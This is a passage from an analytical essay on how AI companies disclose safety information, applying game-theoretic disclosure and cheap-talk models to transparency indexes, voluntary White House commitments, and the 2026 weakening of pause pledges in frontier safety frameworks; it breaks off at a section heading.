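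Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may then publish information showing that things are less bad than they fear. Suppose a leak leads readers to cut their rating of a silent AI company from 0.31 to 0.15. If the company knew all along that it deserved 0.25, it now gains by publishing. A reassuring test report that appears a week after a scandal but is dated months earlier therefore shows that the company had been withholding it.

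This model also applies to a company's decision whether to test. When *p* is 80%, a company with no evidence gets a rating of 0.31. If it runs the test and publishes only a result above the cutoff, its average rating is 0.55, so it should test unless doing so costs more than about 0.24. Suppose a law requires every company that has a result to publish it but does not require anyone to test. Readers would then know that a silent company had not tested, and would rate it 0.5. A company that tested would also get 0.5 on average, so it would have no reputational reason to test. A rule meant to stop companies hiding results could therefore leave the public with fewer results, unless it also made testing compulsory.

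### When a warning speeds up a competitor

How much disclosure hurts an AI laboratory may depend on how good its models are. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Defenders learn from such a warning that they need to act, and competitors learn that the laboratory has built something powerful.

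Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this situation as a game between two laboratories. Laboratory A may have verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research has reached an important milestone, which outsiders cannot see. If A publishes its evidence, defenders protect themselves and an accident becomes less likely. Its competitor, Laboratory B, then decides whether to keep to its schedule or bring forward its next large investment, such as a training run.

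A's warning contains no technical details, but it suggests that A is ahead, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects. That makes catching up more valuable to B. The warning also gives B a reason not to rush, because it proves that the danger is real and B would also suffer in an accident. If B does speed up, A loses more when it has a valuable lead to protect, so an advanced laboratory is less willing to warn than one that is further behind.

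In one of Ding's numerical examples, 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced, and B gains from accelerating only if at least 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. If B never accelerated after a warning, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated after a warning, enough advanced laboratories would keep quiet to reduce their share of warnings to 44% (inferred from the model), and B would no longer want to accelerate. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61% of warnings, which brings the advanced share to 60%.

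Advanced laboratories in this example publish 18% of the hazards they find, and the others publish 28%. Even when two laboratories have the same evidence and reporting costs, it can happen that only the less advanced one warns. In the models of Verrecchia and Dye, companies hide evidence because it is unfavourable. Here an advanced laboratory may hide evidence because of what the evidence implies about the laboratory's progress, so readers could be wrong to treat its silence as a sign of carelessness.

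Ding also asks what happens when somebody rewards laboratories for warning the public. The table uses the same example and varies only the reward. Without a reward, a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt it too.

| Outside reward for warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
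|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Larger rewards lead to more warnings but also more racing. A modest reward makes the world safer because the extra warnings do more good than the extra racing does harm. Above a certain size, the harm outweighs the good, and at the largest reward in the table the accident risk is higher than if nobody could warn. An analyst who checked only the published warnings could easily miss this. In the first three rows, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and every warning is accurate.

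In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk when there is no outside reward. A laboratory pays to report and falls behind its competitor, so it warns only when it expects the benefit to safety to exceed the added danger from racing. With an outside reward, warnings may not lower the risk, because the laboratory may issue them for the reward. Ding counts publicity as one such reward, and a better grade on a safety index would be another. An index that gave a lot of credit for publishing evidence of dangerous capabilities might both bring out hidden evidence and encourage racing.

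Ding chose the example's numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. The changes in risk are small compared with the initial accident risk of 3.6%. A positive reward helps only if the laboratory would suffer relatively little from an accident, because a laboratory with more at stake already warns enough. The assurance about unrewarded warnings does not hold if racing endangers outsiders whose losses the laboratory ignores. If A's lead were too large for B to close, news of it would discourage B, so advanced laboratories would have a reason to advertise their progress.

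The evidence that laboratories react in this way is thin. OpenAI expanded its programme that gives trusted users access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and public records don't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results alongside its warning, so competitors could learn about the model directly. OpenAI has said it started a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case it was responding to news of a competitor's progress in mathematics, not to a safety warning.

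Ding considers a confidential channel as a remedy. A laboratory could use it to report a hazard to defenders without its competitor finding out, although fewer defenders would hear of the hazard. In the example with a reward of 3.25, adding this channel cuts the chance that B accelerates after a public warning from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report would use the confidential channel. Reviewers who grade public documents would not see those reports and might lower the laboratories' grades for not disclosing.

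### When the reader sets the terms

Some readers, unlike a reviewer who only grades a company, use what they learn to bargain. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where the reader makes an offer after seeing the evidence, such as a seller setting a price or an insurer writing a contract. The informed party then gains nothing by revealing everything, because a seller who knows exactly what a buyer would pay will charge that amount. The incentive that drives unraveling is therefore missing.

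Suppose a buyer values a product at anywhere from 0 to 100 and can prove true statements about that value. In one equilibrium, buyers reveal their exact values because the seller would assume that a silent buyer values the product at 100. In another, no buyer reveals anything and the seller charges 50, which is his best price when he knows nothing about the buyer's value. In a third, buyers with values below 50 prove this and get a price of 25, while the rest stay silent and pay 50. Each equilibrium holds if the seller responds to any unexpected statement by assuming the highest value consistent with it.

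Ali and colleagues prove that this holds widely. Under their assumptions, an equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to any outcome the two sides could reach if the informed party committed in advance to a rule for revealing information. Full disclosure, complete silence and nearly anything in between are therefore possible, and the theory cannot predict which will occur. These assumptions do not fit an index, because its reviewers make no offers, but they fit better when a regulator decides how much safety spending to demand from a company that knows how much it can afford, or when an insurer sets the price of covering a laboratory's accidents. A company that publishes one set of documents for reviewers, regulators and insurers may hold back facts that would have improved its index grade.

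### What AI companies disclosed in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is useful for studying these effects because it records disclosure item by item. In the 2025 edition, companies scored 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

Companies were more open about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, which help sell a model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three published measurements of how well those safeguards work.

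This is roughly what selective disclosure would look like, but it doesn't prove that the missing results were bad. Some companies may have run no tests, as in Dye's model, and others may have found publication too expensive, as in Verrecchia's. The index gives a point for disclosing an item whether it reflects well or badly on the company, so its scores measure how much companies reveal, not whether they reveal only good news.

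The risk of helping competitors explains some of the differences. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, the subjects they most often claim as trade secrets. They were also most secretive about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and a company that builds relatively cheap models probably has fewer secrets that competitors want. The three companies at the top all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask about data and risks before they build a product on someone else's model.

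Wan and colleagues put more weight on companies' own choices. In each main group of items on how companies build their models, at least one company scored zero and another scored 90% or more. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but not that OpenAI or Google could do so with as little commercial harm.

The index also shows how a company can stay silent without penalty. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part. Only seven wrote their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and ten got no score, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. In Grossman's model, readers would assume the worst about companies that declined. In practice, the ranking shows readers that xAI got a score of 14 but doesn't mention Microsoft.

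### Scores that fell and items that disappeared

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop came from changes to the index, so it doesn't by itself show that AI companies became much more secretive. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from older ones, often with stricter requirements. They also graded four companies for the first time. Those four averaged about 21, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49.

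Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes one of these problems. Seven of those nine scored lower in 2025. The table shows all nine except AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | no |
| Google | 47 | 41 | yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | yes |
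| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | no |

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, when they could add facts they had never published. In 2025, reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much as reports written by companies, partly because outsiders cannot find unpublished facts. That may explain some of Mistral's fall, but it cannot explain Meta's, because Meta wrote its own report in both years. Stricter items may have lowered Meta's score, although IBM and Writer were scored on the same items and improved.

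The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is information that companies disclosed one year and withheld the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, then stopped naming a supplier. Meta reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type. A year later it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips.

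Some of the information companies have stopped publishing bears more directly on safety. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how automated systems and human reviewers detected misuse and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. Its report on the later o3 model included much less about enforcement. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, including help with crime and unqualified medical advice. It published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

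Dye's theory explains most of these cases poorly, because a company that trained a model knows how much data and how many chips it used. Rising disclosure costs fit better. Wan and colleagues connect the withdrawals to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, where the same facts are worth more to competitors. The newer facts may instead have been less flattering, but it is hard to see why the name of a cloud provider would embarrass a company. The researchers give examples but don't count how often companies withdrew information, so we can't tell how common it is.

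### Five large developers in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. All five scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, an index would push the most secretive companies towards the middle but not much further.

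The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that companies with similar secrets and staff would publish similar things even if none of them cared about its rank. These companies disclose little about how they build models, where they have the most valuable secrets, and more about matters such as acceptable-use policies, which a large company has the staff to write. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 items, and Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except for two items. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Meta's disclosures also differ considerably from those of the other four, although its score is close to OpenAI's.

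Companies seem to care somewhat about their scores. After Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 items on average, and their scores rose by an average of nearly ten points. AI21 Labs, which finished third, gained the most, at 19 points. That would be unexpected if companies were only trying to escape the bottom of the ranking.

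## Safety claims that cannot be checked

In the models of selective disclosure, companies could hide their evidence but could not fake it. But many statements in AI companies' documents have no evidence behind them. When a company describes its priorities, or says what it will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous, outsiders cannot test the statement when it appears. Such cheap talk can still inform readers, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

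### How much a slightly biased company can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of cheap talk. In it, the reader wants to guess the sender's type exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount, called the bias.

Suppose an AI company's safety level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its bias is 0.1, so a company at 0.5 wants readers to guess 0.6. It does not want them to guess 1, perhaps because customers who overrated its models that badly would use them for jobs the models fail at. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the readers' guess and the guess that side wants.

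When readers can't check exact numbers, they can't take them at face value. If they did, a company whose true level is 0.5 would report 0.6. Once readers learned to subtract 0.1, companies would add another 0.1, and the numbers would soon mean nothing.

A coarser statement can still be credible. Suppose companies below 0.3 call their safety "low" and the rest call it "high". Readers guess 0.15 when they hear "low" and 0.65 when they hear "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 0.3 wants readers to guess 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two words. A company at 0.2 wants readers to guess 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it chooses to call its safety "low".

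The same reasoning gives the split for any bias *b*. If the split is at *x*, readers guess *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. The company at the split wants readers to guess *x* + *b*, which must be halfway between those two guesses, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25, the split is at zero and no company says "low". The table shows the most informative outcome for several biases.

| Bias | Distinct messages | Splits | Readers' guesses |
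|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 |

At a bias of 0.2, only the worst tenth of companies admit to a problem. The rest all say "high," so readers learn very little from that message. A worse outcome is also always possible, in which readers ignore every message and companies therefore have no reason to choose their words carefully.

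Companies also lose when they can't be believed. With a bias of 0.1, a company's average loss is 0.093 if its messages mean nothing, 0.041 if it can say "low" or "high", and 0.01 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that outcomes with such splits exist. The theorem is correct, and the paper gives a sound proof.

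### A company that always wants a higher grade

Every company graded by a safety index wants a higher grade, however safe it is. If one of two uncheckable statements led readers to guess a higher level of safety, every company would make that statement, and readers would learn nothing from it. When a company says "safety is our first priority", readers can therefore only guess that it is as safe as the average company. Longer or more technical wording doesn't help if readers can't check it.

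*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) shows that a sender whose wishes are known can obtain a given payoff by talking only if some way of revealing information would never leave it with less. With a single grade, no payoff better than that of silence meets this condition, because any information that lifts some companies above the average must push others below it.

All this assumes that readers infer the company's motives. If some readers take statements at face value, safety talk can raise a company's rating without conveying any information.

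### Claims that trade one quality against another

A company's statement can be credible if it helps the company in one respect and hurts it in another. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that this holds even for a sender who always wants every rating to be higher.

Suppose a company has two independent safety qualities, A (how well its models resist misuse) and B (how well it protects them from theft), each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the company says "we are better at A than at B" and readers believe it, they guess 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If it says the reverse, the guesses swap. The total is 1 either way, so if both qualities count equally, the company gains nothing by lying about the order.

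With weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, every company would claim to be better at A, because that claim earns 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.57, while claiming to be better at B earns 0.43. Readers would then learn nothing from the simple comparison.

The comparison can be credible if readers adjust for the weights. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that a credible comparison always exists when readers know what the sender wants. In this example, a company would call A its strength unless B's distance above 0.5 is more than about 0.57 times A's. A company at 0.70 on A and 0.65 on B would then call B its strength, although A is slightly better. On hearing "A is our strength", readers guess about 0.60 for A and 0.28 for B. On hearing "B is our strength", they guess 0.40 and 0.72. Both pairs give a weighted total of 0.5, so the company has no reason to lie. Praising A, which counts for more, raises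 readers' guess for A only a little and lowers their guess for B a lot.

Reviewers' estimate of the weighted total stays at 0.5 whatever the company says. When a safety index's overall score is a weighted average, reviewers can therefore learn from cheap talk which domains are a company's strongest, but not whether the company is safer overall. A company at 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B makes the same statement as one at 0.2 and 0.1.

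*Comparative Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) showed that as the number of independent qualities grows, a full ranking comes close to revealing each one's value. If each quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of two has an expected value of 2/3, and the best of five has an expected value of 5/6. But a real company's safety qualities are probably not independent. Careless management may neglect security, testing and whistleblowers alike, and a ranking would not show that all three are poor.

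Comparisons can help the company as well as the reader. Suppose a company sells two models, and a hospital will buy a model only if it expects the model's safety to be at least 0.6. If the company says nothing, the hospital expects 0.5 from each and buys neither. If the company says which of the two is safer, the hospital expects 2/3 from that one and buys it.

Readers can make this adjustment only if they know what the company is trying to maximise. Small doubts about that do not prevent communication in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, but companies write for investors, customers and regulators as well as index reviewers, and these audiences care about different things. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also lets its reviewers choose the weights within each domain, so a company can only guess them.

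### When lying is expensive

Most real statements fall between evidence that nobody can fake and claims that anyone can make without consequence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty might come from a later audit that could expose the lie, the work of faking the numbers, or people's dislike of lying. An AI company that misreports a test also risks exposure by employees and contractors who saw the result, and new laws that punish false statements add to the penalty.

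In a simplified version, a company at some level from 0 to 100 wants readers to guess its level as high as possible, but loses 0.05*e*² points for exaggerating by *e* points. Companies stop at 10 points, where the penalty is 5, because each further point of exaggeration would lose them more than it gains. In equilibrium, nearly every company claims 10 points more than the truth (those near the bottom exaggerate by less), and readers subtract 10.

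A company at 60 therefore claims 70, and readers correctly guess 60. The exaggeration carries a penalty worth 5 points. If the company claimed 60, readers would still subtract 10 and guess 50, so it would avoid the penalty but lose 10 points of rating. Kartik calls this language inflation. Readers are not fooled on average, and the inflated claims still carry information.

Claims stop distinguishing companies at the top of the scale, because no company can claim more than 100. In this example, every company above about 84 claims 100, and readers guess 92 for all of them. If the penalty for lying were twice as large, companies would exaggerate by 5 points instead of 10, and only those above about 92 would claim 100. An index based on inflated claims could therefore separate poor companies from middling ones but not rank the best.

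Kartik also let senders stay silent or speak vaguely without penalty. If the sender strongly wants to be overrated, this version reproduces both older theories. Readers learn nothing when lying carries no penalty, and they learn nearly everything when the penalty is prohibitive, because the unraveling argument applies in that case.

### False reports, vague statements and promises

If outside testers find several ways around a company's safeguards and the company reports that they found none, its report is false. The testers know this, so the company risks exposure, and the costs of lying in Kartik's model apply.

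A vague statement is hard to prove false. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that says it is "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards". Even a company with very poor security could probably say this truthfully. Companies that want to avoid lying therefore have a reason to be vague, and readers can reasonably give vague statements no weight.

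A promise about the future is neither true nor false when a company makes it. The company is stating what it intends, or what it wants readers to think it intends. Outsiders may later be able to check whether the company kept the promise, but only if they can tell that the promised condition has been met.

A company can also withdraw a promise before it falls due. This possibility makes the promise worth less from the start, even if the company was sincere and published nothing false. Suppose pausing a training run would do a company 100 units of harm, secretly breaking a pledge to pause would do 80 once people found out, and openly withdrawing the pledge would do 30 through lost trust. The company will withdraw the pledge. It would keep the pledge and pause only if pausing did less than 30 units of harm, and a harsher penalty for secret breaches wouldn't change that. Readers should therefore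 judge a pledge by how much the company would lose by taking the least harmful way out of it.

### Pledges to pause development

The most demanding promises in AI companies' safety frameworks were pledges to stop development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

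Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It split the old requirements into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists can differ widely. For a model that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams make new biological weapons, the industry list calls for a strong argument from developers that neither using nor stealing the model will make such groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly level 4 security on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of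 the model, and to send policy recommendations to governments.

Anthropic added some obligations at the same time, promising a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but will grade its own progress on them. An appendix, still in the July 2026 version of the policy, sets out what Anthropic will do if it is confident that other relevant developers are also following the industry list.

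Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*:

- Its thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
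- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. RAND considers its own level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible".

In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

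The other three companies' changes are less dramatic on paper, and not all of them happened in 2026. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. According to FLI's summary, it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in light of the risk that other developers' models already pose, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. The reasoning is presumably that OpenAI's restraint doesn't protect anyone from a danger that another company has already released. The framework still provides for halting development at the highest capability level, "Critical", but an FLI reviewer called the new flexibility a rollback.

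FLI's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Under the April 2026 version, the company releases a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not specify who that is. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed concerns similar to Anthropic's, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulation.

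Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. A model now counts as "Critical" if, among other things, continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk then decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. One reviewer said Meta had also weakened its commitments to pause. Reviewers found that all the developers' frameworks let companies apply their rules less strictly when competitors do not follow similar ones.

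These changes could all have happened without anyone lying. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead, so by its own account it withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its commitments. Some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. The dispute is hard to settle because the thresholds are ambiguous, and unless people can tell for certain when a model has crossed one, they can't be certain that the company was obliged to pause.

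Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be right, but it depends on how much competitors would do in Anthropic's absence, which nobody has measured. A company that simply did not want to lose sales would make the same argument, so the argument alone is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's past conduct is better evidence. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for more capable models, although it was unsure whether its models had passed the relevant thresholds. The old promise did change what the company did, and Anthropic itself calls the burden reasonable. Whether it would have kept the promise under a heavier burden is unknown.

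Some of the new procedures also leave evidence. For example, FLI notes that if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must explicitly approve it, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Outsiders can at least ask whether the board and the trust approved.

### Is it transparent to publish a withdrawal?

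Anthropic says it could have defined the safeguards for later levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead it chose to acknowledge the problems "transparently".

This defence has some force, because a company that announces it will not pause alone discloses something unfavourable about itself. A competitor that privately reached the same conclusion but left its old pledge online would look more committed. Anthropic also keeps earlier versions of the policy on its website. It provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which made the largest changes.

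But publishing the withdrawal does not restore the reason the pledge gave outsiders to expect a pause. A company can also be open about a change and still be wrong to make it. FLI recommends that Anthropic reverse the change, and one reviewer argued that the retreat had weakened safety frameworks "across the board", because other companies now have less reason to make binding commitments. Even so, Anthropic received the highest Safety Frameworks grade of the nine companies, a B-.

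Conditional pledges have since replaced unconditional ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI points out that these offers take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

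A company risks almost nothing by offering a joint pause while a deal looks unlikely, so companies that want a pause and companies that oppose one can both make the offer. The offer becomes more informative as a deal gets closer, because a company that doesn't want to pause then runs a real risk that others will accept.

### What companies did about their promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues tried to check an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and that Apple signed in 2024. The commitments cover subjects such as testing models for danger, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently.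 They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Model weight security was the weakest area, with a headline average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. Palantir scores zero in the introduction but full marks in the detailed results. Using the detailed score would raise the average for this area to 23%.

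The researchers used only information that the companies had deliberately published, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. A point therefore means that the company has published a document that meets the criterion. A zero means that the researchers found no such document, so the company may have done nothing or may have acted without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

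Publishing nothing counts directly against a company under that commitment. Only five of the 16 had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others may technically have owed no report, because the original text covered only models more powerful than those already available, and they may never have built one.

A company's silence about weight security is much weaker evidence of poor practice. Suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, and that 40% of these publish enough to earn the point, while 10% of the others earn it with a well-written document. A company with the point is then 80% likely to protect its weights well. A company without it is still 40% likely to do so, only slightly below the initial 50%. Companies also have a legitimate security reason to say little, although Wang and colleagues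 note that at least one company met each of the weight security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The indicators made little sense for a few of the 16 companies, which build few models or none.

High scores can be just as hard to interpret. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images earned the points automatically. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers blame the vague wording, because with a promise as broad as "protecting children" they could only reward constructive steps, even if the company did contradictory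 things elsewhere.

Companies' own accounts of their progress had the same weakness. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its commitment to share information. The researchers disagreed, because the commitment was to share more than public information with governments and other companies. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems.

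The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, and they would have had good commercial reasons to report that without promising the White House anything.

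## What the scoring rules pay companies to do

Once companies care about their grades, a safety index influences what they do as well as measuring it. They seem to care at least a little, since companies disclosed more after seeing their draft scores for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. An index that rewards good documents will probably lead companies to write more of them. Whether it also makes companies safer depends on what earns credit and what they give up to earn it.

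### The evidence behind the 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines each indicator in its July 2026 index and collects the evidence for reviewers on grading sheets. The table sorts the indicators by the main kind of evidence that earns a company credit, based on those definitions and sheets. Survey answers count as documents because the company writes them, except for the indicator that only records whether a company answered. The last column assumes that reviewers weight all indicators within a domain equally, though they don't have to.

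| Main evidence | Indicators | Number | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature or statement | EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; answering the survey; endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence; leaders' comments on extreme risks; positions on AI laws | 6 | 10% |
| A published document | All four on safety frameworks; all four on existential safety; company structure; transparency and quality of whistleblowing policy; bug bounties; watermarking; user privacy; system prompts; descriptions of intended model behaviour; reporting to the G7; incident-reporting policy | 18 | 59% |
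| A test the company ran and reported | Dangerous capability tests; methods for drawing out a model's full abilities; trials of how much a model helps people do harm | 3 | 8% |
| Something outsiders measured or observed | Four safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards against retraining; safety incidents; military use; whistleblowing track record | 8 | 17% |
| A check with private access | Independent review of the company's tests; outside testing before release | 2 | 6% |

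Statements and documents account for 24 of the 37 indicators and about 69% of the overall score. Six of these placements are debatable. Other researchers can try to repeat the results in a company's safety papers, a corporate charter legally binds the company, and outsiders can take part in some bug bounties. Lobbying leaves public records, and outsiders can check some watermarks and privacy settings. If all six moved to a stronger row, 18 indicators would still rest on statements and documents.

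The last row is weaker than it looks. FLI found that no company had reported an independent review of its safety evaluations, so the indicator could not distinguish between companies. Four companies named outsiders who had tested their models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind told FLI that they have the final say over what their reports include about those tests.

The scales that FLI gives its reviewers also differ in what they reward. An A for Safety Frameworks requires a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance, and "strong accountability and documentation". That scale has no criterion for whether the company has followed its framework. The scale for Current Harms grades results, from "no meaningful safety failures" to "widespread failures". Risk Assessment combines procedure and results, since an A requires both independent review and "no serious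 harm potential".

### Credit that costs little to earn

Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no safety framework, a little credit for signing general commitments and a little more for having dedicated safety teams. The resulting D- is worth 0.7 points, which adds about 0.12 to the overall score, roughly an eighth of Z.ai's 0.88. xAI earned a D by publishing a framework, although reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing models.

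FLI's analysis of whistleblowing policies shows how companies earn points by describing what they do in writing. FLI scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using published policies and survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for its AI staff but scored 5.6 after describing its arrangements in the survey. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, scored 5.4. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section and scored zero.

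All nine companies scored zero for stating how long they keep whistleblowers' reports and when they delete them. Judging by the published averages, a company could raise its total by 0.4 points with one good paragraph on this, and by almost 0.3 more by promising to monitor for retaliation for a year after each investigation. Employees would benefit from that promise only if the company kept it, which FLI cannot observe.

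Companies can also easily increase their publication counts. For technical safety research, FLI counted 46 publications by Anthropic, 40 by Google DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI. A large gap, such as the one between Anthropic's 46 and Meta's 9, probably reflects a real difference in research effort. But a company could split one study into two papers to overtake a close competitor. Reviewers can also read the papers, so the effect on scores depends on how much they rely on the count.

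### When paperwork competes with safety work

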